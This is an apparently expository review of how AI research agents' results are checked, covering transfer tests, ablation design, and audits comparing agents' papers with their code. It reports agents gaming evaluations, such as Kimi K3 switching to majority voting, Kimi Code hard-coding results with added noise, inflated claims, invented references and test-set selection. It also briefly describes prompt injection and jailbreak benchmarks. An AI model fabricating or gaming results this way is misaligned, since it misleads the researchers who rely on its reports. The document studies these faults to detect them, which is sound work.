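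Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 122 changed how the model learns, through the objective, the update rule, the supervision or the data, and their average score was 0.226. The other 141 changed things like hyperparameters, model capacity and the time budget, and averaged 0.126. A given agent might not have scored higher by changing the objective, since stronger systems may both attempt such changes more often and carry them out better. With higher reasoning effort, the share of submissions that changed how the model learns rose from 8% to 64%, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196.

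### How many settings a search needs

A search can overfit to a few settings just as it can to a few examples. Lyu and colleagues hid one of three settings from two intensive search methods. One evolved a population of programs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the other kept training a smaller Qwen model on the results of its own experiments. Both methods held or raised their scores in the visible settings while their performance in the hidden one fell. Ordinary refinement generalized better. For most models, the performance gap between a deliberately unusual setting and the others narrowed between the first proposal and the final submission.

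Sampling more proposals or allowing more rounds helped on easier tasks, but the gains soon leveled off. On a harder deep learning task, performance leveled off below the best human method. When Lyu and colleagues gave agents web search, detailed derivations from the baseline papers, or textbook theory, the gains were no larger than those from ordinary refinement.

The strongest evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), which varied how many benchmarks agents could optimize. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train a small model out of one of ten bad behaviors, such as deception. They normally optimized the geometric mean of three to five benchmark scores. For all ten behaviors, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw.

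This transfer disappeared when agents optimized for a single benchmark. One team worked on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on the benchmark it had optimized for, but it widened the gap by 11.9% on a second benchmark and closed only 2.0% on a third. Chen and colleagues then repeated the experiment with three teams of eight agents working on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests. The median agent's best method closed 69.3%, 24.2% or 79.2% of the gap, depending on the benchmark. On benchmarks a team had not seen, its winner's average change was within 0.03 of zero.

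### New tasks and new environments

The added settings also have to differ in the right way. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to find ways to train a strong model with labels from a weaker one. They measured the performance gap recovered, (a − w)/(s − w), where a is the trained model's score, w is the weak model's score, and s is the strong model's score when trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods on the task of judging which chat replies people prefer, and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, though this figure is somewhat inflated by selection of the best result, since they could submit as often as they liked.

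Wen and colleagues tested two of the agents' ideas on new tasks, mathematics and coding. They allowed new hyperparameters but no changes to the method. The best-scoring idea worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse there. This suggests that the second method needs a strong model that can already do the task reasonably well without training, which later researchers can check before trying it.

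Some tricks passed tests that should have exposed them. When agents worked directly on mathematics, they found that the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct, and on coding they grouped solutions by the model that had written them. The problems the researchers had set aside for testing were harder but built in the same way as the ones the agents had worked on, so ideas that exploited these patterns worked on them too.

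*The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, October 2026) tested agents' designs in new environments. The agents designed optimizers that learn from simple mathematical functions, and the search ranked each design by how well it trained a simulated four-legged robot called Ant. The researchers then tested the selected designs on seven control tasks that the agents had not used, with 16 new seeds. The design from Claude Opus 5 matched or beat the classical optimizer CMA-ES on five of the seven. The count alone is weak evidence, because a method exactly as good as CMA-ES would win at least five of seven about 23% of the time. Clear margins on most tasks would be stronger evidence.

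Lange and colleagues recommend fixing transfer tests before the search starts. They did not quite follow this themselves, since they ran their test after the agent's draft paper had raised the possibility of limited transfer. But they reported all seven tasks, which avoids the worst danger of reporting only the favorable ones.

Researchers also have to check how an agent measured its result. In another experiment from the same project, agents were supposed to improve the training of a model that solves mathematics problems. In two of three runs with Kimi K3, the agent changed the evaluation instead, for example by letting the model answer several times and taking a majority vote. The instructions had not forbidden this, and the automatic checks missed it, but people found it when they audited the code. A transfer test might have missed it too, because majority voting tends to raise accuracy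 on other mathematics problems even when the training is no better.

### Longer training and larger models

Agents usually search on small models because each experiment takes less compute, but the people who want the result often care about large ones. Lyu and colleagues tested whether agents could handle this trade-off themselves. On five language model pretraining tasks, they replaced two full test runs of a 345-million-parameter model with a compute budget, measured as parameters times training tokens. If each run uses the same amount of text, that budget covers about 13 runs of a 51-million-parameter model. The agents could divide the budget as they wished, but to benefit from this freedom they had to judge which small-model results would hold at full size. Their final scores generally fell. Only GPT-5.4 improved, and it used little of the budget.

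An improvement can fail to hold even when the same program is simply trained again. On the mathematics task, Lange and colleagues retrained the best programs from runs with Claude Opus 4.7. The best reached 68.0% on the test set, against 47.8% for the starting program, so much of the improvement was real. But one program with aggressive hyperparameters, which had looked excellent during the search, sometimes failed to train at all.

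Wen and colleagues tried the hardest change of scale. They took a method that had recovered 0.78 of the gap with a four-billion-parameter student and applied it to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and different preference data. The gain was half a percentage point, within the noise. The method corrects weak labels by using how strongly the larger model prefers one answer to another, and on the production data these preferences were too slight to help. The researchers suspect that they measured the preferences badly, since they tried only one way of asking the model. This was a single attempt at transfer, and a better implementation might succeed.

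Chen and colleagues had more success, with their selected methods still reducing all ten bad behaviors on models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of those used in the search. Their agents had worked against several benchmarks from the start, which may have filtered out narrow tricks. The jump was also easier, from models of a few billion parameters to somewhat larger ones. The researchers had picked the methods for this test by their held-out scores, so it measures how well carefully chosen methods transfer, not typical ones.

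Small experiments can also rule out ideas that would work at larger scale. In the weak-to-strong study, ideas based on reinforcement learning or on examples placed in the prompt mostly failed, but Wen and colleagues think they might work with more capable models. An agent that discards every idea that fails on a small model will miss such methods, and testing whether the successful ideas transfer won't show what it missed.

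### When one setting is enough

Requiring an improvement to hold in new settings and at larger scale may be too strict, since a method that works in only one setting can be very valuable if that setting matters. A company that trains one expensive model doesn't need its recipe to work for anyone else's. The geometric mean in MLS-Bench heavily penalizes specialized methods. A method that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0 in three settings gets an overall score of zero, even though it would be useful to someone who works only in the first two.

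Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best dataset, with only about 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the released version. It would hardly matter to Anthropic if the same examples didn't improve another company's model.

Even a single use usually requires some transfer, though. The safety audit only approximates how the model behaves with real users. A company cannot afford hundreds of full-size training runs, so it has to search on small ones and hope that the result holds at full size, which it did not with Sonnet 4. The replacements in *FrontierCS 2* had to handle queries and inputs that did not exist during development, as any deployed software must.

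A narrow method can also be a reusable insight if people know where it stops working. The weak-to-strong idea succeeded on two of three tasks and failed on code. Knowing the condition it probably depends on makes it more useful than those results alone would.

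## How ablation studies show which change caused a gain

An ablation can show which of a program's changes produced a gain, because it compares two versions of the program that differ in one part. If nothing else differs, the gap between their scores is the effect of that part when the other parts are present. A transfer test doesn't show which change produced the gain, because it tests the whole program.

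### Removing parts, adding parts and testing combinations

Suppose an agent has found two changes, A and B, that improve a baseline, and someone tests all four combinations:

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 70 | 74 |
| With A | 74 | 75 |

A removal ablation starts from the full method, which scores 75, and takes out one part at a time. Removing either A or B lowers the score by 1 point, to 74. An addition ablation starts from the baseline, which scores 70, and adds one part at a time. Adding either A or B raises the score by 4 points, to 74. The full method gains 5 points over the baseline, but the removal effects add up to 2 points and the addition effects to 8.

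The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, divides the total exactly. It averages what a part contributes over every order in which someone could add the parts. A contributes 4 points if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 2.5, and the same goes for B. With n parts, the value of part i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other parts, and f(S) is the score of the baseline plus the parts in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i.

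Which number is useful depends on the decision. An engineer who already uses the full method and wants to simplify it needs the removal effect, which shows that dropping A would lower the score by only one point. Someone who uses the baseline and has time to implement one change needs the addition effect of 4 points. The Shapley value of 2.5 points is a reasonable way to divide credit for a gain, but neither adding A to the baseline nor removing it from the full method would change the score by that amount.

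Shapley values can also hide how the parts work together. Here, the score is 70 with neither part, 74 with either one alone, and 75 with both. The interaction is 75 − 74 − 74 + 70 = −3, so A and B overlap, perhaps because both fix the same problem. If A alone and B alone had each scored 70 and the combination still reached 75, each part would be useless without the other, yet the Shapley values would again be 2.5 each. The four scores are more useful than any summary of them because they show this difference.

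Testing every combination of changes quickly becomes impractical. Karpathy's 20 changes have 2²⁰ combinations, which would take about ten years to test in five-minute runs on one machine, while removing each change once takes 100 minutes. A compromise is to test only the pairs that seem likely to overlap, or to estimate Shapley values from a random sample of the orders in which the changes could be added.

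The log of a keep-if-better loop is already a kind of addition ablation, because it records the gain from each change on top of those the agent had kept so far. In the example, the log would credit 4 points to whichever of A and B the agent found first and 1 point to the other. A later change can also make an earlier one redundant, and the loop never retests the earlier one.

Tables in papers can mislead in the same way. Two of the 82 tasks for research agents in *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) are built around flawed ablation tables. In one, a draft paper's table shows accuracy rising from 61.2 to 66.2, 67.2 and 67.7 as three modules are added in turn. The draft concludes that the first module provides the largest gain, but another module might have shown the largest gain if the order had been different.

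In the other task, three parts can each be on or off, which makes eight configurations, but the draft lists only six. Both missing configurations have part B on and part A off. The draft calls A the most critical part because it raises accuracy from 0.601 to 0.780 when B is off. With A and B both on, accuracy is 0.902. If B alone had reached 0.85, adding A would raise accuracy by only about 0.05, and B would look like the main source of the gain. The agent has to notice the gap in 150 log files and decide whether someone left out those results on purpose.

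In June, the best of the main setups, Claude Opus 4.7 in a minimal harness, passed 68.3% of the 82 tasks. Of 20 combinations of model and harness, 16 passed a task that required finding an interaction effect, but only 9 passed one that required detecting an inflated baseline.

### What makes an ablation convincing

Removing one part of a method usually changes other things too. Suppose an agent adds an attention layer to a model and tunes the learning rate with the layer in place. The version without the layer then runs at a learning rate chosen for a different model. Unless researchers retune that version with as many trials as the full method had, part of the drop in score will come from the poorly suited learning rate.

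The layer also adds parameters, and larger models often score higher regardless of what the extra parameters do. Replacing the layer with something neutral, such as a plain layer of the same size, keeps the parameter count constant, so any remaining gap is more likely to come from attention. Both versions should also get the same compute. The plain version may train faster, so if both run for the same number of steps, the full method's advantage may come only from the extra compute.

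An ablation needs several seeds because it compares noisy scores. If single runs have standard deviation s, the difference between two runs has standard deviation √2·s, and an interaction, which combines four runs, has standard deviation 2s. If s is 0.5 in the two-part example, the one-point loss from removing A has a standard error of 0.7, so it could easily be luck. With five seeds per version, the standard error falls to 0.3.

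Ranking a method's parts is harder than showing that each one matters. When researchers subtract the effect of removing one part from the effect of removing another, the full method's score cancels out, leaving a comparison between two reduced versions that may score almost the same. *YouRA* (2026), which describes a research agent released in October, takes this into account. It tested the removal of each of four parts by comparing the full and reduced systems on ten tasks with three Claude models, which gave 30 matched pairs per part.

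If a part did nothing, each of the 30 differences would be as likely to be positive as negative. The researchers therefore compared the actual average difference with the averages they got by flipping the signs at random. All four parts had a significant effect, even after correcting for testing four at once, but the researchers warn that the tests "do not rank the components".

*AIM* (2026) describes a system that organizes an agent's research ideas, and ranks four parts of the system by how much performance drops without each one. On one task, performance fell from 90.5% by 4.6, 2.9, 2.4 or 1.3 points, depending on which part was missing. The second and third parts differ by only half a point, so their order could easily reverse on another task.

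Researchers should also write down what they expect before they run the ablation, because they can find a plausible reason for almost any result afterward. If the attention layer helps by connecting distant words, removing it should hurt performance more on long texts than on short ones. An equal loss on both would count against that explanation.

Even a well-controlled ablation shows only that a part matters, so the proposed reason it matters needs a separate test. An ablation of batch normalization confirms that it speeds up training but can't confirm the original explanation, that it does so by keeping the distribution of each layer's inputs stable. Santurkar and colleagues tested that explanation by adding noise after the normalization, which made the inputs unstable again, and the networks still trained about as well as without the noise. Engineers could therefore no longer rely on that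 explanation to predict where else batch normalization would help.

### Can language models plan ablations?

*AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) tests whether models can work out which ablations a paper needs. In the author task, a model reads a paper up to the end of its method section and proposes five ablations. Human annotators extracted 230 ablations from the 83 papers in this task. In the reviewer task, the model reads one of 350 full conference submissions and proposes two missing ablations. Three AI judges compare these with the ablations that the actual reviewers requested.

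In the current version of the benchmark, which includes models from 2026, GPT-5.4 did best. It found 45% of the original ablations on average, with 52% on the author task and 37% on the reviewer task. An agent that could inspect the files and work in several steps did no better than a single prompt.

This measure penalizes a model for proposing a good ablation that isn't in the paper, but such proposals were rare. Of 105 proposals that the researchers checked by hand, 58 matched an ablation in the paper and only seven of the others were valuable. Models were better at proposing to remove a part than to replace it, and their replacements were often just different hyperparameters. A proposal can also be too broad. For a paper that pretrains graph networks with two generation tasks, Llama 3.1 suggested removing the whole pretraining stage. That would show whether pretraining helps, but not which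 of the two tasks is responsible.

Ten doctoral students in machine learning also each tried the author task on one paper. They scored 0.66 on F1, which combines the share of proposals that match original ablations and the share of original ablations found, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.43. Each student chose a paper from a list of 15 and probably picked a familiar topic, so the gap may be smaller in general.

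*ABGEN* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made the task easier by naming the part to test. Its 1,500 examples come from 807 papers on language processing. The model receives the background, the method and the main results, and has to design an ablation of the named part. Experts then rate the design from 1 to 5 on its importance, its consistency with the paper, and whether someone could follow it. In July 2025, the best model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, averaged 4.11 and human experts averaged 4.80. The largest gap was in consistency with the paper, where the model scored 4.00 and the experts scored 4.93. The models tested are now well over a year old, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

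The results on AI judges are more worrying. The main judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gave the experts' designs 4.82, 4.84 and 4.33 on the three criteria and DeepSeek's 4.80, 4.85 and 4.39, missing a difference that was obvious to human raters. Zhao and colleagues then compared 14 judges with human ratings of individual designs. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a correlation of only 0.31 on overall quality. Newer judges may be better, but a research agent that uses a language model to approve its own ablations needs evidence that the judge can tell good designs from bad ones.

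Zhao and colleagues also found that after experts gave up to 50 words of feedback on each of 20 designs that had scored poorly, GPT-4o's average rating for whether someone could follow the design rose from 2.0 to 4.6. Some of this rise was probably regression to the mean, since the researchers picked the designs for their low scores and did not test a second attempt without feedback. But the increase is large enough that the feedback probably accounts for much of it.

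### Ablations that agents run

A model that plans a good ablation may still fail to run it. In *AblateCell*, Xia, Yao and colleagues (2026) built an agent that both plans and runs ablations. It first reproduces a published result, then edits separate copies of the code to remove or change parts. In April, the researchers tested it on three programs that predict how cells respond to genetic changes. It completed 88.9% of the work from start to finish, compared with 59.0% for six human experts who had two hours per task and at most five debugging attempts per experiment.

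The agent cannot test every part, so it treats choosing the next ablation as a bandit problem. It favors the kinds of changes that have affected the score most so far, but also tries kinds it has rarely tested. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it found 14 of the 15 parts (93.3%) that experts considered among the five most important in each program, while a simple rule found 40%. The agent could also search papers about such programs, and its accuracy fell to 70% without that search, so it may have identified some of the 14 by reading rather than by experiment.

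Xia and colleagues call a part critical if removing it changes the score by at least 5%. This works poorly for overlapping parts. In the two-part example, removing A or B alone changes the score by 1.3%, so neither would count as critical, although removing both would lower the score by 6.7%.

The apparent importance of a part also depends on the metric. In one of the programs, removing a network that passes information between related genetic changes increased the squared error by 89.7%, but lowered the correlation between predictions and measurements by only 0.012. When the researchers ablated their own agent by replacing the bandit method with random choices, its task completion rate barely changed (from 88.9% to 88.1%), but its accuracy at finding the important parts fell from 93.3% to 53.3%.

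Other research agents now run ablations routinely. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Google Cloud that tests each part of a new method, drops the parts that do not help and refines the rest. A second agent checks whether the breakdown is clean, and the system revises the method if it isn't. By September, the system had improved on the published methods in 86 of 107 papers. That is good evidence that it can raise scores, but it does not show that its ablations identify the right causes. If an agent revises a method until the ablation table looks clean, some of that cleanness will be luck, just as the best of a hundred runs looks better than it is. A final ablation with fresh seeds would reduce this problem.

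An agent can also credit a gain to an idea that its code never implemented. *AIM* has an auditor that checks for such mismatches and for invalid results before the agent draws lessons from an experiment. Removing the auditor caused the 2.9-point drop mentioned above, which the researchers attribute to bad evidence spreading into later rounds.

### What 10,469 experiments could not separate

Researchers would save compute if they could learn what mattered from the thousands of experiments agents leave behind, without running more. Li (2026) tried this in March in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*. Over 27 days, Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro had run 10,469 experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam videos. Each experiment used a pretrained model, the backbone, to turn video frames into features, and trained a smaller encoder to interpret the sequence. The agents chose the backbone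 and the encoder, along with settings such as the loss function and learning rate.

Li grouped the experiments by their combination of backbone and encoder and calculated

η² = Σ n_g (ȳ_g − ȳ)² / Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

where n_g is the number of experiments in group g, ȳ_g is their average score, ȳ is the overall average, and yᵢ is the score of a single experiment. This is the share of the variance that lies between groups and not within them. It came to 94%, and Li concluded that the agents had searched for better architectures instead of merely tuning hyperparameters.

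However, the share of variance that architecture explains depends heavily on which options are in the pool. Suppose two backbones average 0.90 and 0.60 over the same number of experiments, and tuning moves the scores of both by a standard deviation of 0.03. Architecture then explains 96% of the variance. If the weaker backbone averaged 0.88 instead, architecture would explain only 10%, even though tuning would affect scores as much as before. Li's pool had some very weak options. One backbone, the smaller version of DINOv3, scored 0.556 on a scale where guessing gets about 0.5, while the best program, built on the video model V-JEPA 2, scored 0.9245.

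The share also depends on how often the agents tried each option. When Li took ten experiments from each group, the share fell from 94% to 50%. Among the programs that used V-JEPA 2, the choice of encoder explained only 3.5%. So "architecture" here mostly means which pretrained backbone the agents chose.

Li's second dataset undermines the conclusion about the agents. It consisted of 31 randomly chosen configurations for a different set of collision videos, and architecture explained 75% of the variance. No agent had chosen these configurations, so a high share cannot show that an agent searched intelligently. The small sample also inflates the figure. If 31 experiments fell into 12 groups that did not really differ, noise alone would produce an average share of 11/30, or 37%. The best backbone was also different on these videos, so the first result may not hold on a new task.

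Only 1,337 of the 10,469 records had complete enough configurations to analyze, and the 94% comes from 838 of those. People also had to fix four bugs late in the campaign. One had contaminated the test data in 8,730 experiments, and two others had made the code ignore the loss function and pooling method the agents specified. In the affected experiments, a comparison of two loss functions would have run the same program twice. The best score rose from 0.848 to 0.925 during the three days of fixes, and Li acknowledges that the fixes accounted for most of the full campaign's progress.

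Li has better evidence that the agents helped. After the fixes, the agents' best score in the first 50 experiments was 0.985, compared with 0.965 for 50 random configurations. (These scores must come from a different evaluation than the campaign's best of 0.9245.) This comparison suggests that the agents' choices were better than random, but it doesn't show which choices raised the score.

A designed ablation could show that. Researchers would combine each of the six backbones with each of the five encoders, give every combination the same tuning budget and run it with several seeds. Twenty tuning trials and five final seeds per combination would make 750 experiments. Li's experiments took at most about ten minutes each, so these would need at most about 125 GPU-hours, or 4% of the 3,227 the campaign used.

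The design should also test why V-JEPA 2 did well. Li suggests that features from a video model suit a task that unfolds over time, but model size could matter too, since the larger version of DINOv3 scored 0.824 and the smaller one 0.556. A fair test would compare V-JEPA 2 with an image model of the same size. Researchers could then replace every clip with copies of a single frame. If V-JEPA 2 does better because it captures motion, it should then lose most of its lead over the image model.

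## Checking agents' papers against their code and rerunning them

Scores, transfer tests and ablations are only useful if the reported numbers come from the experiments the paper describes. An agent can describe an experiment it never ran as fluently as one it did run. But agents leave behind their code, logs and result files, so readers can check their papers more thoroughly than most human research.

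### Four levels of checking

Suppose the agent in the batch-size example writes a paper reporting that smaller batches lower the loss from 0.998 to 0.990. The quickest check is to look for those numbers in the log. This catches invented results and copying errors, but it doesn't show how the numbers got into the log.

The next level is a rerun, which catches edited logs, results left over from an older version of the code, and programs that don't run at all. But a rerun will produce the same loss of 0.990 if the script accidentally changes the learning rate along with the batch size, or if it just prints 0.990 without training anything.

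Rebuilding an experiment from its description is a stronger check than rerunning the original code, because whoever rebuilds it is unlikely to make the same mistakes. It also shows whether the description leaves out an important step. But a failed replication is hard to interpret, since the fault may lie with the original study, the description or the person who rebuilt the experiment. And if that person measures the loss on the same text as the original study, a successful replication can share any bias toward that text.

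The strongest check is to test whether the conclusion holds on new data. This catches results that fit only one dataset, including those that scored best by chance in a long search. It can still miss a wrong explanation. For example, smaller batches may help on every text for a reason the agent never considered.

A paper that passes a stronger check might still fail a weaker one. If an agent invents a loss of 0.990 but is right that smaller batches help, a test on new data would support its conclusion even though the agent never ran the experiment. The first three levels can also miss a paper that reports correct numbers but draws a conclusion those numbers don't support.

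### What the files behind 117 papers contained

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, compared agents' papers with the files behind them. Their setup, ResearchArena, gives an ordinary coding agent a computer science topic and short guidelines. The agent then chooses an idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. In May, they reported results for three agents: Codex (running GPT-5.4), Kimi Code (Kimi K2.5) and Claude Code (Opus 4.6). Each agent wrote three papers on each of 13 topics, from compiler optimization to privacy. The 117 papers cost about $1,000 in total.

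Each paper went through three kinds of review. An AI judge called the Stanford Agentic Reviewer read only the manuscript. All three agents then reviewed the paper with read-only access to its code, logs and results. Finally, two of the researchers inspected the paper and its files together.

| | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the manuscript alone (0–10) | 4.93 | 5.45 | 4.24 |
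| Score from agents that saw the files (0–10) | 4.51 | 4.60 | 3.38 |
| Paper does not match its files | 5% | 31% | 77% |
| Invented or incorrect references | 8% | 36% | 72% |
| Underpowered experiments | 41% | 26% | 82% |
| Planned work missing | 21% | 18% | 33% |
| Experiments planned per paper | 5.7 | 10.6 | 13.2 |
| Hours spent per paper | 6.8 | 13.0 | 4.1 |

Judged by the manuscripts alone, Claude Code seemed to do about as well as human researchers. The same AI judge gave an average of 5.34 to 100 rejected submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference, and 5.59 to 100 accepted ones. With a gap of only 0.25 points, the judge is not much use for telling good research from bad. Human reviewers' scores for the same two groups differed by 1.52 points, although this comparison slightly favors the humans because the conference used their scores to decide which papers to accept.

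Scores fell when reviewers could see a paper's files. The most extreme case was a Kimi Code paper on differential privacy, a way of limiting what a model reveals about its training data. The manuscript alone scored 5.3, about the same as a rejected human paper, but all three agents that could see the files gave the paper zero.

The drop in the average score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reviewers changed along with their access to the files. With the files, Codex gave the 117 papers an average of 2.9, Claude Code gave 4.0, and Kimi Code gave 5.7. The average from the manuscripts alone was 4.9, so if Kimi Code had been the only reviewer with access, seeing the files would have appeared to raise the scores. A fair test would have the same agents review each paper with and without its files.

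The counts from the human inspection are more convincing. The researchers counted a mismatch when a paper's numbers disagreed with its results or logs, or when it described components or settings that the code did not have. They found mismatches in 2 of Codex's 39 papers, 12 of Claude Code's and 30 of Kimi Code's. With so few papers, Codex's true rate could be as high as 17%, still far below Kimi Code's. The figures for references are harder to interpret because they combine works that don't exist with real works cited with the wrong authors or other details.

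Some mismatches were exaggerations, as in a Claude Code paper on compilers that reported results for 87 benchmark programs when its files covered only 20. Others were fabrications. In a Kimi Code paper on adapting image models, the code contained the desired results as constants and added random variation to them to produce the "measurements". Rerunning that code would give roughly the numbers in the paper, so someone has to read the code to discover that no experiment took place.

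The AI reviewers sometimes missed such problems even with the files in front of them. Under their instructions, any disagreement between the paper and the results was grounds for automatic rejection, but they gave the compiler paper an average score of 5.3, well above the average for Claude Code's papers.

Zhang and colleagues called an experiment underpowered if it was too small for its claim, for example if it used one small dataset or a single seed. They also compared each agent's plan with its code to find baselines and ablations that the agent had promised but never run. Codex's low mismatch rate came partly from its modest plans. It proposed about six experiments per paper and often presented the work as a pilot study, so it had little to invent but also produced little evidence. Kimi Code planned more than twice as many experiments and spent the least time on them.

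When Zhang and colleagues reran Codex on much faster hardware for the eight topics that required a GPU, its average score fell slightly, from 4.50 to 4.26. Faster hardware doesn't help an agent that plans a small study. The result may not apply to the other two agents, which planned more ambitious studies and were not rerun.

None of the 117 papers met the standard of a leading conference, though a few contained something other researchers might use. One Claude Code paper studied ways to detect when an algorithm for finding causes is relying on a false assumption. It found that assumptions about the distribution of the data were fairly easy to check, while checks of assumptions about the causal structure did little better than guessing. The finding would be reusable if true, but the experiments were too weak and disorganized to rely on.

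These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may make up results much less often. The rate also differed fifteenfold between agents tested at the same time, so one model's rate is not a reliable estimate of another's.

### Four faults that a rerun can miss

A rerun can also miss faults in how an agent chose its data, its metrics or its winning method. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) designed tests for four such faults and applied them to Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2, two systems that carry out research and write whole papers. The systems had to classify strings of colored shapes according to a hidden rule, such as "the fourth symbol is red and the number of squares is even". The researchers invented this task so that no model could have memorized the answers.

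The first fault is choosing easy benchmarks. Luo and colleagues offered each system 20 datasets of varying difficulty, under random names and in random order, and asked it to pick four. The systems could see the best existing score on each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones. The AI Scientist-v2 made 47% of its choices from the easiest fifth of the datasets. When the researchers removed the existing scores, this fell to 18%, about what random choice would give. Agent Laboratory took the first four datasets on the list in 82% of the runs in which it chose any. This makes its results less misleading than choosing easy datasets would, but it is no better as a scientific method.

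The second fault is data leakage, where information from the test set gets into training. Luo and colleagues randomly flipped the labels of 20% or 30% of the test examples. A method that has learned the rule perfectly scores 80% or 70%, because its correct answers on the flipped examples count as wrong. With 10,000 test examples, luck can add at most one percentage point, so a much higher score suggests that the flipped labels got into training.

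Six of the 40 runs went over the limit, four of them with scores above 97%. The test was meant to detect leakage, but the researchers found none when they read the code. Instead, the systems had used only part of the test data or generated new data, and some of their papers did not mention it. In a talk about *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, Kasirzadeh said that the systems do peek at test data, but the paper's results don't support this.

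To look for misuse of metrics, Luo and colleagues defined two equally reasonable versions of accuracy. One gives more weight to strings with many different shapes, and the other to those with many colors. They then flipped test labels so that one accuracy fell more than the other. A system that reports only the higher accuracy is choosing its metric to look good.

Neither system did this consistently. When the instructions listed the shape version first, Agent Laboratory reported only the shape version in all 20 runs, whether or not its score was higher. When the color version came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. In the other three, it reported only the shape version, which made its results look better, but three cases are too few to show a pattern. The AI Scientist-v2 reported neither version in 16 of its 40 runs and used its own metrics instead.

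The clearest problem was selection after the fact, in which a system tries several methods and uses their test scores to choose which one to report. Luo and colleagues took five experiments from a project and ranked them so that the best one in training and validation was also the best on the test set. They then reversed the test scores and changed nothing else. A system that doesn't use test scores to select would make the same choices both times.

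| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist-v2, original | AI Scientist-v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems changed their choices, and The AI Scientist-v2 now picked the worst experiment about half the time. This is the same selection bias as in a keep-if-better loop, but it is more harmful because it uses up the test set, leaving no unbiased score for measuring how much of the gain is luck. Rerunning the winning code would give the same inflated score, and the paper may omit the rejected attempts.

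The logs do record those attempts. Luo and colleagues built an AI auditor on Gemini 2.5 Flash and tested it on 200 projects for each type of fault, half of which had the fault. The auditor was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, no better than chance, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. Detection of data leakage improved most, from 46% to 80%, although the researchers had planted those leaks by hand and natural ones may be harder to spot.

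Even with the files, this auditor could only suggest where people should look. It detected 78% of the faults but raised a false alarm on 30% of the sound projects. If one paper in ten had a given fault, only about 22% of the papers it flagged would have it. Newer models would probably do better, but having the logs should still help, since even a better model can't find a discarded experiment in a paper that doesn't mention it.

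### Agents that rerun and rebuild research

Agents can do much of the checking themselves, and researchers have built benchmarks to measure how well they do it. CORE-Bench, which Zachary Siegel, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests whether an agent can run the code of a published paper and answer questions about the results. In December 2025, Kapoor declared the benchmark solved in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

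The harness mattered as much as the model. On the leaderboard for the hardest version of the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 78% with Claude Code and 42% with an older harness. Kapoor's team also had to correct some of the automatic grades by hand before it could call the benchmark solved. Since then, rerunning working code has not been the main obstacle to checking a paper.

Rebuilding a study without its code is harder. In 2025, Giulio Starace and colleagues at OpenAI released *PaperBench*, which tests whether agents can replicate 20 machine learning papers from scratch. The original authors helped break the work into 8,316 separately graded tasks, and the team built a second benchmark to test the AI judge that grades them. The best agent at the time, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21%, and doctoral students did better on the papers they attempted.

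LLM Stats' *PaperBench* leaderboard now has a single entry, 63.5% for Kimi K2.5. The leaderboard doesn't give the test conditions, so the gain over 21% is only a rough guide to progress. But the same model produced mismatches in 30 of 39 papers in ResearchArena. A model can apparently rebuild experiments well from a detailed description and still make up the results of its own experiments.

In August, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) released Replica, the largest recent set of replication tasks, in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*. They created 310 tasks by removing one results figure at a time from 100 well-known papers on machine learning and its uses in science. The agent reads the rest of the paper and has one hour, on a seventh of a GPU, to redo the experiment behind the missing figure. Most of the original experiments were much larger, so the agent usually has to design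 a smaller version that still tests the same claim.

An AI judge based on GPT-5.5 then spends ten minutes with the agent's code and the original figure, and can rerun the code. It grades the attempt on five things:

- how closely the new figure resembles the original
- how well the results support the paper's claim
- whether the code really carries out the experiment described
- how well the agent used its computing time
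- whether the agent followed its instructions without cheating

The score is the average of the five grades. Another model writes specific criteria for each task without seeing the original figure, which stops the criteria from depending too much on details such as axis range.

Falck and colleagues used these scores to train Faraday, an agent built on a 27-billion-parameter model. Faraday plans the replication and hands the programming to Codex. It beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5 on 60% of the 68 tasks kept out of training.

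One training task shows what the judge is supposed to reward. The original study trained a small network to produce precisely timed rhythms. At first the training failed for both Faraday and Codex. Codex then started the network close to the desired behavior and picked a moment in training when the output looked right. Faraday stopped its coding assistant from building the network by hand and found a training procedure that worked. Both approaches can produce a convincing figure, but only Faraday's tests whether a network can learn the rhythms.

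#### How far to trust the judge

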